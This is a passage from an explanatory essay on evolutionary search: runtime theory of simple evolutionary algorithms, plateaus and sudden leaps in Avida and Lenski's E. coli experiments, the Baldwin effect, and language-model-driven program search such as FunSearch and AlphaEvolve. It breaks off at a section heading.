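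Even if the factor stayed at 180 for the largest models, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would instead take about 2 × 10^29. The round bowl suggests that the factor would grow with the number of directions that matter, but nobody has measured how many matter when a large model is trained from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues see a possible use for evolution where data are scarce and computation is plentiful, because a larger population can learn more from the same text.

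### Where there are no slopes to follow

Gradient descent requires that a small change to a parameter produce a small, predictable change in the error. Many useful tests don't meet this requirement. A program passes or fails, and a robot's success may be clear only at the end of a long task. Evolution and reinforcement learning can both handle such tests, but evolution has an advantage when tasks involve many actions and the reward comes late.

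Evolutionary search also suits designs with discrete choices. The small language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained from scratch had only whole numbers between −127 and 127 as parameters. Gradient descent has to rely on approximations for such a model because there is no slope between 3 and 4, while an evolutionary search can test both values directly. The same holds for systems that combine a neural network with a calculator or a database, because backpropagation can't pass through those parts.

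The advantage is clearest in searches for a network's structure or for a program, because no series of small steps leads from "add" to "multiply", or from five layers to six. Researchers usually combine the two methods in these searches. Evolution generates a structure, gradient descent trains it, and the search then scores the result. Training each candidate takes a lot of compute, so the search can evaluate far fewer of them.

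Real and colleagues warn that earlier searches of this kind often succeeded because experts had supplied building blocks so good that random search did nearly as well as more advanced methods. Selection made a much larger difference when the search had only elementary operations to work with, but even for trivial tasks, acceptable programs could be as rare as one in a trillion. When good programs are that rare, a source of better-than-random variations, such as a language model that proposes changes to code, could save more evaluations than any improvement in selection.

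## Why evolutionary runs stall and then leap

Evolutionary runs stall and then leap when useful variations are rare. A run then spends nearly all its time on candidates it throws away, so the best score stays flat until one lucky variation raises it in a single evaluation. For simple problems, mathematicians can calculate how long the flat stretch will last.

### Four scoring rules

Theorists usually analyse the simplest method, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent, a string of n bits, and one offspring. At each step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. One bit flips on average, but often none do, and occasionally several do.

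Four standard test problems score strings of bits. The first counts the ones in the string, and the second does the same but has a gap just below the best string. The third, leading ones, counts only the ones before the first zero, so 11101111 scores 3. A one adds nothing to this score until all the bits before it are ones, like the gene in Yudkowsky's example that helps only individuals who already have another gene. The fourth problem is the hardest because every string scores zero except a single hidden target.

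The table shows how many evaluations the algorithm needs on average to find the best string. The number e is about 2.72, and the gap is three bits wide.

| Problem | Average evaluations | For 100 bits | Time at 1,000 per second | If the string is twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting ones | about e n ln n | about 1,250 | 1.3 seconds | 2.3 times as many |
| Leading ones | about 0.86 n² | about 8,600 | 9 seconds | 4 times as many |
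| Gap of three bits | about e n³ | about 2.65 million | 44 minutes | 8 times as many |
| Hidden target | about 1.6 × 2^n | about 2 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^19 years | 10^30 times as many |

*Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) reports the formulas for counting ones and for the hidden target. The formula for leading ones comes from *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), and the formula for the gap comes from *An Extended Jump Functions Benchmark for the Analysis of Randomized Search Heuristics*. For 100 bits, the exact average for counting ones is somewhat lower than the formula gives, because the formula leaves out smaller terms that *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014) works out. *Agentic Algorithm Design* notes that the times stay the same if the best string is a secret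 pattern instead of all ones.

All four problems use strings of the same length, and each has exactly one best string. The scoring rule alone changes the search time from about a second to more than four billion times the age of the universe.

The algorithm does slightly worse than random guessing on the hidden target because about 37% of its offspring are exact copies of the parent, and evaluating them provides no information. A version that skips evaluating these copies needs only about 0.54 n² evaluations for leading ones and matches random guessing on the hidden target.

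A misleading score can be worse than no score. Doerr notes that if every improvement leads away from the best string, a search over strings of n bits can take n^n evaluations on average, which is 10^200 for 100 bits.

### A run with one gap

With 100 bits and a three-bit gap, a run starts with about 50 ones and reaches 97 within roughly 700 evaluations. It then has to flip only the three remaining zeros, all at once, which happens about once in 2.65 million evaluations.

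The best score climbs quickly from about 53 to 100, stays there, and then rises to 103 in a single step. (The rule adds three points to the number of ones outside the gap.) The climb to 100 takes up about 1/4,000 of an average run. In about two cases out of three, someone who stopped the run after a million evaluations would have seen no progress for more than 99.9% of that time, and might well conclude that 100 was the limit.

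The string keeps changing during the wait. About one offspring in 90 gains a one and loses another, which leaves the score the same, so the algorithm accepts it. But every string with 97 ones is three flips from the target, so this drift doesn't bring the search any closer.

Each additional bit in the gap multiplies the wait by about 100, the length of the string. At a thousand evaluations per second, a four-bit gap takes three days to cross and a five-bit gap takes ten months.

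Programmers can shorten the wait by making larger changes. If each bit flips with probability 3/100 instead of 1/100, the average wait falls to about 710,000 evaluations. But this rate is best only for a gap of three bits, and it makes the climb take about two and a half times as long. *The Runtime of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2019) describes algorithms that choose a new rate at random for each offspring, usually low and occasionally high, so the programmer doesn't have to know the gap's width. It also reports faster results with crossover, which can combine strings that have their zeros in different places.

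Large changes help little on an easy slope. Doerr points out that offspring with several flipped bits barely affect the time needed to maximise the number of ones in a bit string. A programmer who doesn't know the landscape therefore can't tell in advance whether to favour large or small changes.

### Drifting until an exit appears

Many landscapes are easier to search than one with a gap, because some equal-scoring candidates are only one mutation away from a better one. Equal-scoring candidates connected by single mutations form a neutral network, and a population can drift through it until a mutation happens to produce a better candidate.

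Suppose a programmer changes the scoring rule so that strings with 98 or 99 ones score the same as strings with 97, making the gap a flat region. A search that flips one random bit at a time and accepts equal scores then needs about 170,000 evaluations to get from 97 ones to 100, a sixteenth as many as with the gap. For a flat region five bits wide, it needs about 1/330 as many as with a five-bit gap. The score doesn't guide the search across either a gap or a flat region, but the search can keep partial progress in a flat region because it accepts equal scores.

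Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999), in *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, find the same contrast in whole populations. A population usually escapes along a neutral path if one exists, orders of magnitude faster than it could cross a valley of lower scores. Otherwise, it is most likely to cross the narrowest valley, even if a wider one is shallower. Mutants in a valley leave few descendants, so their lineage usually dies out within a few generations. A wider valley takes more mutations to cross in that short time, while a deeper one only shortens the time somewhat.

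A population can also stall where there is no valley. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998) compared an infinitely large population with finite ones. In an infinite population, every string would soon exist, and the better ones would only have to multiply. A finite population contains a tiny share of the possible strings, so it can't improve until a better one appears. They call the resulting pattern epochal evolution, in which short bursts of improvement separate long periods of nearly constant scores.

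*The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* (Crutchfield and van Nimwegen, 1999) follows one such run in detail. Each string has 30 bits, divided into three blocks of ten, and scores one point for each block with the right pattern. Of the roughly one billion possible strings, about 3.1 million score 1, 3,069 score 2, and one scores 3. The population has 250 strings, and each bit mutates with probability 0.005.

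| Generation | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | All strings score 0. |
| About 20 | One string completes a block, and its descendants take over. |
| About 60 | A string with two complete blocks appears. |
| About 70 | Strings with two blocks have spread. |
| About 170 | A string with all three blocks appears. |
| About 200 | Its descendants have spread. |

The waits get longer partly because there are fewer ways to raise the score. At the beginning, completing any of the three blocks raises it, but by the end only one block is left. The strings keep changing during the last wait, when a typical line of descent picks up about five mutations in the unfinished block, none of which changes its score.

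The run found a one-in-a-billion string in about 42,500 evaluations. A search scored on the number of ones in the string would have needed only a few hundred, because every correct bit would have raised the score.

The drift isn't completely random. *Adaptive evolution on neutral networks* reports that populations tend to move to the parts of a network where the most mutations are neutral. The paper also lists examples of epochal evolution in fossils, bacteria, transfer RNA molecules and digital organisms. What happened near generation 2,660 of Thompson's tone circuit may be another case, though nobody has established that.

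### A logic function in Avida

The problems so far were built for mathematical analysis, and their designers knew how a stalled search could escape. Avida is a less tidy test, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how evolution can produce a function too complex to arise in one step.

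The researchers chose EQU, a function that checks whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. A program needs many instructions to perform it, and the ancestor could only copy itself. Performing EQU multiplied a program's processing speed by 32. Programs could also earn smaller rewards for eight simpler logic functions, which the researchers knew could be combined to build EQU.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler functions were also rewarded. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it didn't evolve in any of them. The simpler functions were useful parts of EQU, and rewarding them kept them in the population until they could be combined. Without those rewards, there was in effect nothing to guide evolution toward EQU.

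The first programs able to perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but EQU also needed many earlier mutations that had accumulated since the original ancestor, over thousands of generations. An observer who watched only for EQU would have seen nothing until the final mutations occurred.

Lehman and colleagues report that every solution to EQU was different, with lengths ranging from 17 to 43 instructions. No single simpler function was essential. Having many routes to a solution makes the task much easier than the gap problem, which has only one correct combination of changes.

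Some mutations on the way to EQU were harmful when they occurred, a few of them seriously. This is an exception to Yudkowsky's rule that every intermediate step must be useful at the time. A harmful mutation can survive for a few generations, and occasionally another mutation makes it part of something useful before it dies out. But the results from the 50 populations without smaller rewards suggest that harmful mutations like these couldn't replace a series of useful steps.

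### Bacteria that began to eat citrate

Lenski found a similar pattern in living organisms, where nobody had chosen the intermediate steps. In 1988 he started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor. Every day, his laboratory moved 1% of each population to fresh liquid, where it grew a hundredfold in a little under seven generations. The liquid contained glucose for the bacteria to eat and citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take up when oxygen is present.

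After about 31,000 generations, bacteria that could eat citrate appeared in one of the twelve populations. They were bad at it at first, but further mutations improved the ability, and about 2,000 generations later the population suddenly grew to several times its earlier size.

Citrate use could have come from a single, extremely rare mutation that might have happened at any time. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski could check because the laboratory had frozen samples throughout the experiment. They restarted evolution from many of these samples and reported in 2008 that citrate use evolved again only from samples taken at about generation 20,000 or later, and rarely even then. Earlier mutations must have prepared the population without enabling it to eat citrate.

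Later genetic work identified the mutation that first made citrate use possible. *E. coli* already had a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. The mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed a copy of the gene next to a switch that is active in oxygen. The bacteria could then use this existing gene to take in citrate when oxygen was present.

The long wait also depended on the conditions of the experiment. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich reported obtaining citrate-eating *E. coli* within about a hundred generations by selecting directly for the ability. The 31,000 generations therefore show how long citrate use took to evolve when glucose was available and selection mostly favoured bacteria that used it faster, not how hard citrate use is to evolve in general.

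Average fitness, measured in competition with the ancestor, rose much more smoothly across the twelve populations. After 50,000 generations, the bacteria grew about 70% faster than their ancestor. Most of this gain came early, but fitness kept rising along a power law, a curve that flattens without reaching a ceiling. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski showed in 2013 that a power law fitted to the first 20,000 generations predicted later fitness well.

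Someone with that curve could have predicted how fast the bacteria would grow at generation 50,000, but not that one population would start to eat citrate. A smooth trend in overall performance can therefore be reliable and still fail to predict a new ability.

### How learning can fill a gap

Many organisms improve through learning as well as evolution. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that learning could guide evolution even if offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. An animal born with nearly the right behaviour can learn the rest and survive, so selection favours animals that start out closer to it. This is called the Baldwin effect. In Lamarckian evolution, by contrast, offspring inherit the improvements their parents acquired.

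Programmers can use either the Lamarckian or the Baldwinian method. In both, a local search improves each candidate, and the algorithm scores the improved version. The Lamarckian method puts the improved version into the population, while the Baldwinian method keeps the original but gives it the improved version's score.

*A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) proves how much the two methods help on a problem full of traps. The algorithm has to fill a string of k-bit blocks with ones, from left to right. A finished block earns k points. The first unfinished block earns more points the fewer ones it has. With four-bit blocks, 0000 earns three points, 0001 two, 0011 one and 0111 none. Selection therefore pushes the block away from the solution, 1111.

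Without learning, all four zeros have to flip at once. Learning adds a local search that repeatedly makes whichever single flip raises the score most. This search turns 0111 into 1111, so three flips are enough in the Lamarckian method. But it also turns 0001 and 0011 back into 0000, which erases partial progress.

The Baldwinian method keeps that progress because it leaves the inherited strings unchanged. It gives 0001 and 0011 the same score as 0000, because local search turns them into 0000, so the population can drift from 0000 to 0011 by neutral mutations. One more flip gives 0111, from which learning reaches the solution. Benito and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows as n^(k+1) without learning, as n^k with Lamarckian learning, and, however long the blocks are, as n² with Baldwinian learning.

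Learning also costs evaluations. If the local search has to evaluate all n neighbouring strings before each flip, the totals grow as follows:

| Bits per block | Without learning | Lamarckian | Baldwinian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁴ |
| 4 | n⁵ | n⁵ | n⁴ |
| 5 | n⁶ | n⁶ | n⁴ |

The Baldwinian method takes the most computation on narrow traps, because its strings stay unfinished and each new candidate has to learn the missing bits again. It takes the least on traps of four bits or more. The table gives only growth rates, so it doesn't show how long a string must be before this advantage appears.

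Benito and colleagues also tested the methods on networks of up to 1,200 nodes. One task was to find as many nodes as possible with no direct connections between them. On one set of large random networks, runs averaged 30.7 nodes without learning, 37.8 with the Lamarckian method and 42.1 with the Baldwinian one. A specialised program found 45.6. On a different task, the runs without learning came within 5% of the best method.

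These experiments favour learning somewhat, because each method could score up to 40,000 candidates and the local search's work didn't count towards that limit. On the first task, the local search also had built-in knowledge of the problem, because it repaired candidates by removing conflicting nodes. The proof is better evidence that learning can remove a trap, while the experiments suggest that learning also helps on less artificial problems.

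Searches that combine evolution with gradient descent are often Baldwinian, because they pass on a network's structure but not what it learned in training. This helps only if training can complete a partly evolved solution. If no candidate learns anything useful, all candidates get the same score, so selection can't guide the search toward the target.

### How predictable the leaps are

The timing of a leap may be nearly unpredictable, even to an observer who knows that one is possible. In the gap problem, each evaluation has the same small chance of success, so a run that has waited five million evaluations is no closer to its leap than one that has just reached the gap. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) describes the wait with a geometric distribution, which also describes how many rolls of a die it takes to get a six. When the average wait is 2.65 million evaluations,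 one run in twenty leaps in under 136,000, and one in twenty needs more than 7.9 million.

Waits become more predictable when a run consists of many of them, because lucky and unlucky ones partly cancel out. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1998), in *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, measured this with strings whose blocks had to be completed from left to right. The table adds the gap problem and leading ones for comparison:

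| Problem | Average evaluations | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| One gap of three bits | 2,650,000 | 100% |
| 4 blocks of 10 bits | 190,000 | 53% |
| 6 blocks of 6 bits | 55,000 | 55% |
| 8 blocks of 8 bits | 530,000 | 40% |
| 10 blocks of 5 bits | 120,000 | 41% |
| Leading ones, 100 bits | 8,600 | 18% |

A leap isn't always permanent. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield found that their algorithm was fastest when mutation was almost strong enough to destroy what it had found. New best strings often appeared and died out within a few generations. One run found the best possible string after about 325 generations, kept it consistently only between generations 530 and 570, then lost it until after generation 800. A program that always copies its best string doesn't have this problem.

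The citrate experiment suggests a way to detect an approaching leap that isn't visible in the score. Researchers can save copies of the population at regular intervals, rerun each copy many times with different random numbers, and count how often it leaps. If runs from later copies leap more often, the population has been accumulating useful changes. In the gap problem, the success rate would stay the same throughout the wait because there is nothing to accumulate. The method is much easier with software than with bacteria, but it may require many times the computation of the original run.

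Not all successful runs depend on rare leaps. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied searches in which language models proposed the variations. It found that the best models made frequent small improvements, while the weaker ones typically made rare breakthroughs and then stagnated.

### How much a leap in score means

The size of a leap depends on the scoring rule. Crossing the gap takes more than 99.9% of an average run but adds only three points to a score of 100. EQU made programs 32 times as fast because the researchers had chosen that reward. In the run with three blocks of ten bits, a block with nine correct bits scored the same as one with five, so completing a block always looked equally sudden. A test that counted correct bits would have shown some of the progress beforehand.

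The new abilities in these experiments were also narrow. EQU is one logical operation, and the citrate mutation let the bacteria eat one more food. Neither experiment measured anything like general ability, so a leap in either score is weak evidence of how suddenly a machine could become more intelligent.

Suppose general ability consists of 100 separate skills, each of which arrives in a sudden leap. If the waits are independent and equally long on average, about 63 skills, give or take five, will have arrived after one average wait. The total rises smoothly and predictably, even though each skill arrives suddenly. But if all 100 skills depend on one missing component, such as a better way to learn, they could all arrive soon after that component does.

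The dispute over human origins is partly about which of these cases describes the difference between apes and people. In an evolutionary search, researchers could directly investigate which kind of leap has occurred by giving the candidates many different tests that were not used for selection. If one variation improves the results on most of them at once, the leap is probably general. If it raises only the score used for selection, the population has acquired a new skill or found another way to exploit the scoring rule.

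## Language models as the source of variation

Evolutionary runs stall for so long because nearly every random variation is useless. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used language models to generate the variations instead. A computer still scores the candidates and keeps the better ones, but most of the variations are now programs that run, and many are changes a human programmer might have tried.

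### Why random edits fail

A small change to one parameter of a neural network usually affects its behaviour only a little, while a small change to a program often breaks it. Researchers who evolved programs therefore had to choose carefully which instructions and mutations to allow, which limited what could evolve.

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) replaced random mutation with a language model trained on changes programmers had made to files on GitHub. The model had learned to predict each change from the original file and the programmer's short description of the change. To get a mutation, the researchers gave the model a program and a vague description, such as "Small change to make_walker function".

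They first compared the model with random mutation on a short function that adds four bits and reports whether the sum is odd or even. They introduced up to five bugs. Four were misspelled variable names, and the fifth made the function divide by three instead of two. Each method had to fix all the bugs in a single edit. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as the number of bugs rose, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The language model could fix all five. Additional misspelled names hardly affected its success rate, but the fifth bug, which was of a different kind, lowered it.

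Random mutation had to make five independent repairs at once, much like crossing a five-bit gap. But a programmer who notices one misspelled name will check the others, so the repairs tend to occur together. The language model had learned this kind of regularity from real code.

The result also changes what counts as a local optimum. A program with five bugs is five separate changes away from the correct one under random mutation, but one step away for the language model. Both searches use the same scoring rule but can reach different programs in one step, so one may get stuck at a program where the other does not.

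### Walking robots and cap sets

In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues evolved Python programs that build two-dimensional walking robots from weights and springs. The language model had not been trained on programs for this task. Each run started from a simple design written by hand and tested 1,024,000 edits. The search sorted the robots into 1,728 categories by height, width and mass, and kept the one that travelled furthest in each category. A slow robot with an unusual shape could therefore survive because it didn't compete with faster robots of other shapes. Runs from most of the starting designs filled nearly every category.

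The model's knowledge of ordinary code still mattered. It proposed better changes when the researchers described the robots with typical Python commands than with bare lists of parts. Training the model further on edits that the search had accepted also greatly improved later runs.

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, applied the idea to unsolved mathematical problems. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it to look for large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, chosen from a grid on which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other. The two-dimensional grid has nine points, and its largest cap set has four. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, and nobody knows the size of its largest cap set. The largest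 known had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

The researchers wrote most of the program, which considers the points in order of priority and adds each one unless that would complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that sets the priorities, which at first gave every point the same priority. In each round, the system showed the language model two earlier versions, the better one last, and asked it to write another. Reaching the results took about a million proposals. To maintain variety, the system evolved several separate populations and periodically replaced the worse half of these populations with copies of good programs from the rest.

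Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that breaking an established record shows that a discovery is new and doesn't come from the model's training data. This is convincing for the cap set itself, since no text can have contained a set that nobody had found. But the language model only had to write short, plausible functions, and the results didn't depend much on which model wrote them. Most of the mathematical judgement was in the scoring function and the human-written part of the program.

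In the code evolved for a related problem, the researchers noticed that the best function treated the coordinates in a highly symmetrical way, and this helped them construct better sets than the original search had found.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can change whole files of code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the following loop:

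1. The user provides a complete program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any candidate. The program can be crude at first.
2. AlphaEvolve picks one program from its archive to improve and several others as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, instructions and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model proposes an edit by quoting the lines to replace and writing new ones. In the published experiments, a fast Gemini model supplied many of the ideas, and a slower, more capable one supplied occasional better ones.
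4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, runs the new program and scores it. The easy tests come first, so it can discard bad programs cheaply.
5. It adds the program and its scores to the archive, which is designed to keep a variety of programs as well as the best ones, and returns to step 2.

In a genetic algorithm, the score only determines which candidates reproduce. In AlphaEvolve, the score also goes into the language model's prompt, often with the program's output, so the model can respond to what went wrong. Turing had hoped that an experimenter who traced a weakness to its cause could think of a change to fix it, and in AlphaEvolve the language model does some of this diagnosis and repair.

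The three systems differ a good deal in scale:

| | Evolution through Large Models | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evolves | Short Python programs that build robots | One function of up to 10 to 20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines in any programming language |
| Proposals needed | About a million per run | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score a candidate | Short, in a cheap simulation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Up to hours, on many chips at once |

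With fewer proposals, developers can spend more computing time testing each one. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing time on one candidate. At that rate, 5,000 candidates would take 500,000 hours, or three weeks on a thousand machines. A million candidates would take the same machines more than 11 years.

The systems in the table worked on different problems, so the table doesn't measure how much the language models improved. The number of proposals also excludes the computation used to train those models. Part of the computation that a random search would use on useless candidates is instead done during pretraining, and one pretrained model can be used in many searches.

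### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of two 4-by-4 matrices (tables of numbers). The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 matrix of blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which include the real numbers.

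Because the entries can themselves be blocks, the saving grows with the size of the matrix. Multiplying two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns involves five levels of 4-by-4 blocks, and the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they either can't be applied to blocks or work only in an arithmetic that has just two numbers.

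AlphaEvolve also set records for 13 other matrix sizes. For 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 matrices, it only matched the best known methods.

The language models found the 48-step method indirectly, by evolving a program that uses gradient descent to find the numbers in such methods. They improved the program through 15 successive changes. Some added random noise to help the search explore, and others rewarded solutions made of integers or half-integers.

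Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the improvements are small. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. It lowered the bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In one packing problem, it reduced the side of a hexagon that contains several smaller ones from 4.000 to 3.942. The problems were curated, and many were suggested by mathematicians who helped to formulate them, so the 20% is weak evidence of how AlphaEvolve would perform on open problems in general.

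The researchers tested whether evolution was necessary by running a version that repeatedly asked the language models to improve the original program, without building on earlier successes. It did worse on both problems tested, matrix multiplication and touching spheres. Using only a small language model also gave worse results on matrix multiplication. Both selection and the quality of the proposals therefore contributed.

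### A scheduler and a faster training run

Google has also used AlphaEvolve in its own data centres, where a job may fill a machine's memory while much of its processing capacity remains idle. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula for choosing a machine for each job. If the job would take a share c of a machine's free processing capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is −(c + m + m/c + c/m), and the scheduler prefers machines with higher scores.

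The last two terms lower the score least when c and m are equal. If a job would take 20% of both resources on one machine, that machine scores −2.4. If it would take 10% of the processing capacity and 40% of the memory on another, that machine scores −4.75, so the job goes to the first. An engineer can see why this leaves fewer resources stranded. According to Novikov and colleagues, the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Google DeepMind reported in its public announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), that the formula had already been in use for more than a year.

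AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used to train Gemini, the family of language models on which AlphaEvolve runs. This made the operation 23% faster but shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, so the operation must have taken up about 5% of training time. A large gain in a small part of the work adds little overall, which is also Yudkowsky's explanation of why Engelbart's tools did not produce runaway improvement. Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate and say that each round of feedback takes months.

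### Google's figures for 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a company post of 7 May, reports results from many other fields. These are some of the company's own figures:

| Use | Reported result |
|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Electricity grids | A neural network found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
| Quantum computing | Circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier optimised ones |
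| Google's Spanner database | 20% less data written to storage for each request |
| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | Routing 10.4% more efficient |
| AI training at Klarna | One large model trained twice as fast |

The post doesn't list unsuccessful attempts, so these figures can't show how often the method works. Their size also depends on the starting point. A 0.7% gain in a system that experts had optimised for years may have been harder to find than a doubling of speed elsewhere. The mathematician Terence Tao describes a more modest benefit in the same post. He says mathematicians can now quickly test a conjectured inequality for counterexamples, which improves their intuition and helps them find proofs.

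In July, Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers. In *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, Beyer (2026) explains that customers supply a baseline algorithm and their goals, and receive human-readable code. He says early users solved problems they had previously found intractable, but he gives no figures.

### Frequent small gains

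Final results like these don't show whether a run improved steadily or in one lucky jump. Zhang and colleagues, whose finding about small improvements came up earlier, recorded every run from start to finish. They tested 15 language models on eight tasks: two each in planning routes, writing prompts, finding equations that fit data, and writing rules for packing items into bins. They ran each model twice on each task, with 30 generations of ten candidates per run, for a total of 72,000 candidates.

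How often a run set a new best score explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the model's ability to solve the task without evolution, measured by the best of 12 attempts. The novelty of the candidates explained almost none of the variation. The more successful models usually stayed close to solutions that already worked, while weaker ones often moved to very different solutions without improving them.

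The correlation is partly to be expected, because a run that keeps setting new records tends to end with a high score. A second experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues let another model write some of the proposals, provides better evidence. This model was about as good as the original at solving the task directly but less good at improving an existing solution. On the 60-city route and the packing task, the results got steadily and sharply worse as its share of the proposals increased. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the task was to write prompts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in more than their ability to make small improvements.

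These results suggest that a language model can make successes frequent in a search where they were rare, but they don't show that plateaus disappear. Each run tested only 300 candidates, whereas the run with a three-bit gap described earlier took about 700 evaluations to reach its plateau. Most of the new records also came in the early generations. This experiment would not have revealed whether a run that climbed quickly for 30 generations would then stall for the next 3,000.

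### Edits that return to the same programs

When no small change raises the score, a search can still drift by neutral mutations until one does. Language models may be much worse at this than at finding changes that raise the score. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied where repeated edits lead without selection. They asked a language model to change a small program, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid edit whether or not it improved the program.

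The programs controlled an agent that moved on a grid. They were written in a small language with instructions such as "turn left" and conditions such as "is there a wall ahead". The researchers counted the different programs and the different structures in each chain. Two programs had the same structure if they differed only in details such as left versus right.

The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 differently worded instructions and three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains. In 87% of them, the model produced fewer than 20 structures in 300 steps, with a median of about ten. Random mutation, which replaced part of the program with a random piece of code, produced about 143, so the programming language allowed much more variety than the model produced.

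The wording of the instruction made an enormous difference. The researchers ran 30 more chains for each of four instructions:

| Source of variation | Different programs, on average | Different structures, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | about 270 | about 143 |
| Model asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
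| Model asked for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Model asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. Gurkan and colleagues could not easily predict which wordings would prevent this, since instructions with similar meanings sometimes had very different effects.

The choice of model mattered too. In one chain, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only six programs, all with the same structure. GPT-5 Mini, when it reasoned before answering, produced as many as 225 structures, more than random mutation did. But the comparison had only one chain for each combination of seven models and four instructions, so it's weak evidence about any particular model.

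Variety has no value in itself, and most of the programs that random mutation produced were presumably useless. The study counted structures but didn't test how the programs behaved. It also used a language that must be rare in any model's training data. Gurkan and colleagues leave open whether selection would push a model away from the programs it produces most often.

Together with the results of Zhang and colleagues, the study suggests a trade-off. Staying close to familiar solutions helps a search find improvements, but it may prevent the search from getting past regions where similar programs all score about the same. If the next improvement requires an unfamiliar structure, a model that keeps returning to the same few structures may never propose it. This may be one reason all three systems described above store a variety of programs instead of only editing the best one.

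### Going beyond what the model knows

*Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general argument that repeated sampling has limits. A language model writes an answer piece by piece, usually choosing pieces to which it assigns a high probability. Under certain assumptions, the chance that a long answer falls outside the model's typical range shrinks exponentially with its length. If the right answer lies outside that range, asking the model many more times hardly helps. Combining parts of different answers can produce candidates that the model would almost never write in one attempt. Xu and colleagues use this argument to motivate their method, and they note that an unusual candidate isn't necessarily correct.

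Selection can also move the search outside the typical range, because it can keep each partial success, as in Worden's example of the sense organ. AlphaEvolve's matrix program took 15 changes. If a model proposed each change once in ten attempts, the search would need about 150 attempts, compared with about 10^15 to get all 15 at once. The final program may then be far beyond anything the model could write in one attempt, even though each change was well within its ability. This calculation fails if the model would never propose one of the changes, or if the score doesn't rise until several are in place.

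Most of the resulting program's content still comes from the model and the starting program. Choosing the better of two candidates supplies at most one bit, so selection among 4,000 candidates supplies at most about 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. A 200-line program with 40 characters per line takes up 8,000 bytes. The scores and outputs in the prompt provide some further information. These searches work in thousands of steps largely because the model has already learned how people write programs, whereas the original hope for evolutionary search was that nobody would need to know how to build the result.

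They have nevertheless produced knowledge that wasn't in any training text, such as the 512-point cap set and the 48-step multiplication. It's less clear whether they have produced new kinds of method. Adding noise to a search and favouring whole numbers are techniques specialists already know, even if nobody had combined them in this way for this problem. A machine more intelligent than its designers might need only a long series of such combinations, or it might need an idea that looks unpromising to anyone who has learned from existing work. The results so far support only the first possibility.

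### Dependence on the automatic score

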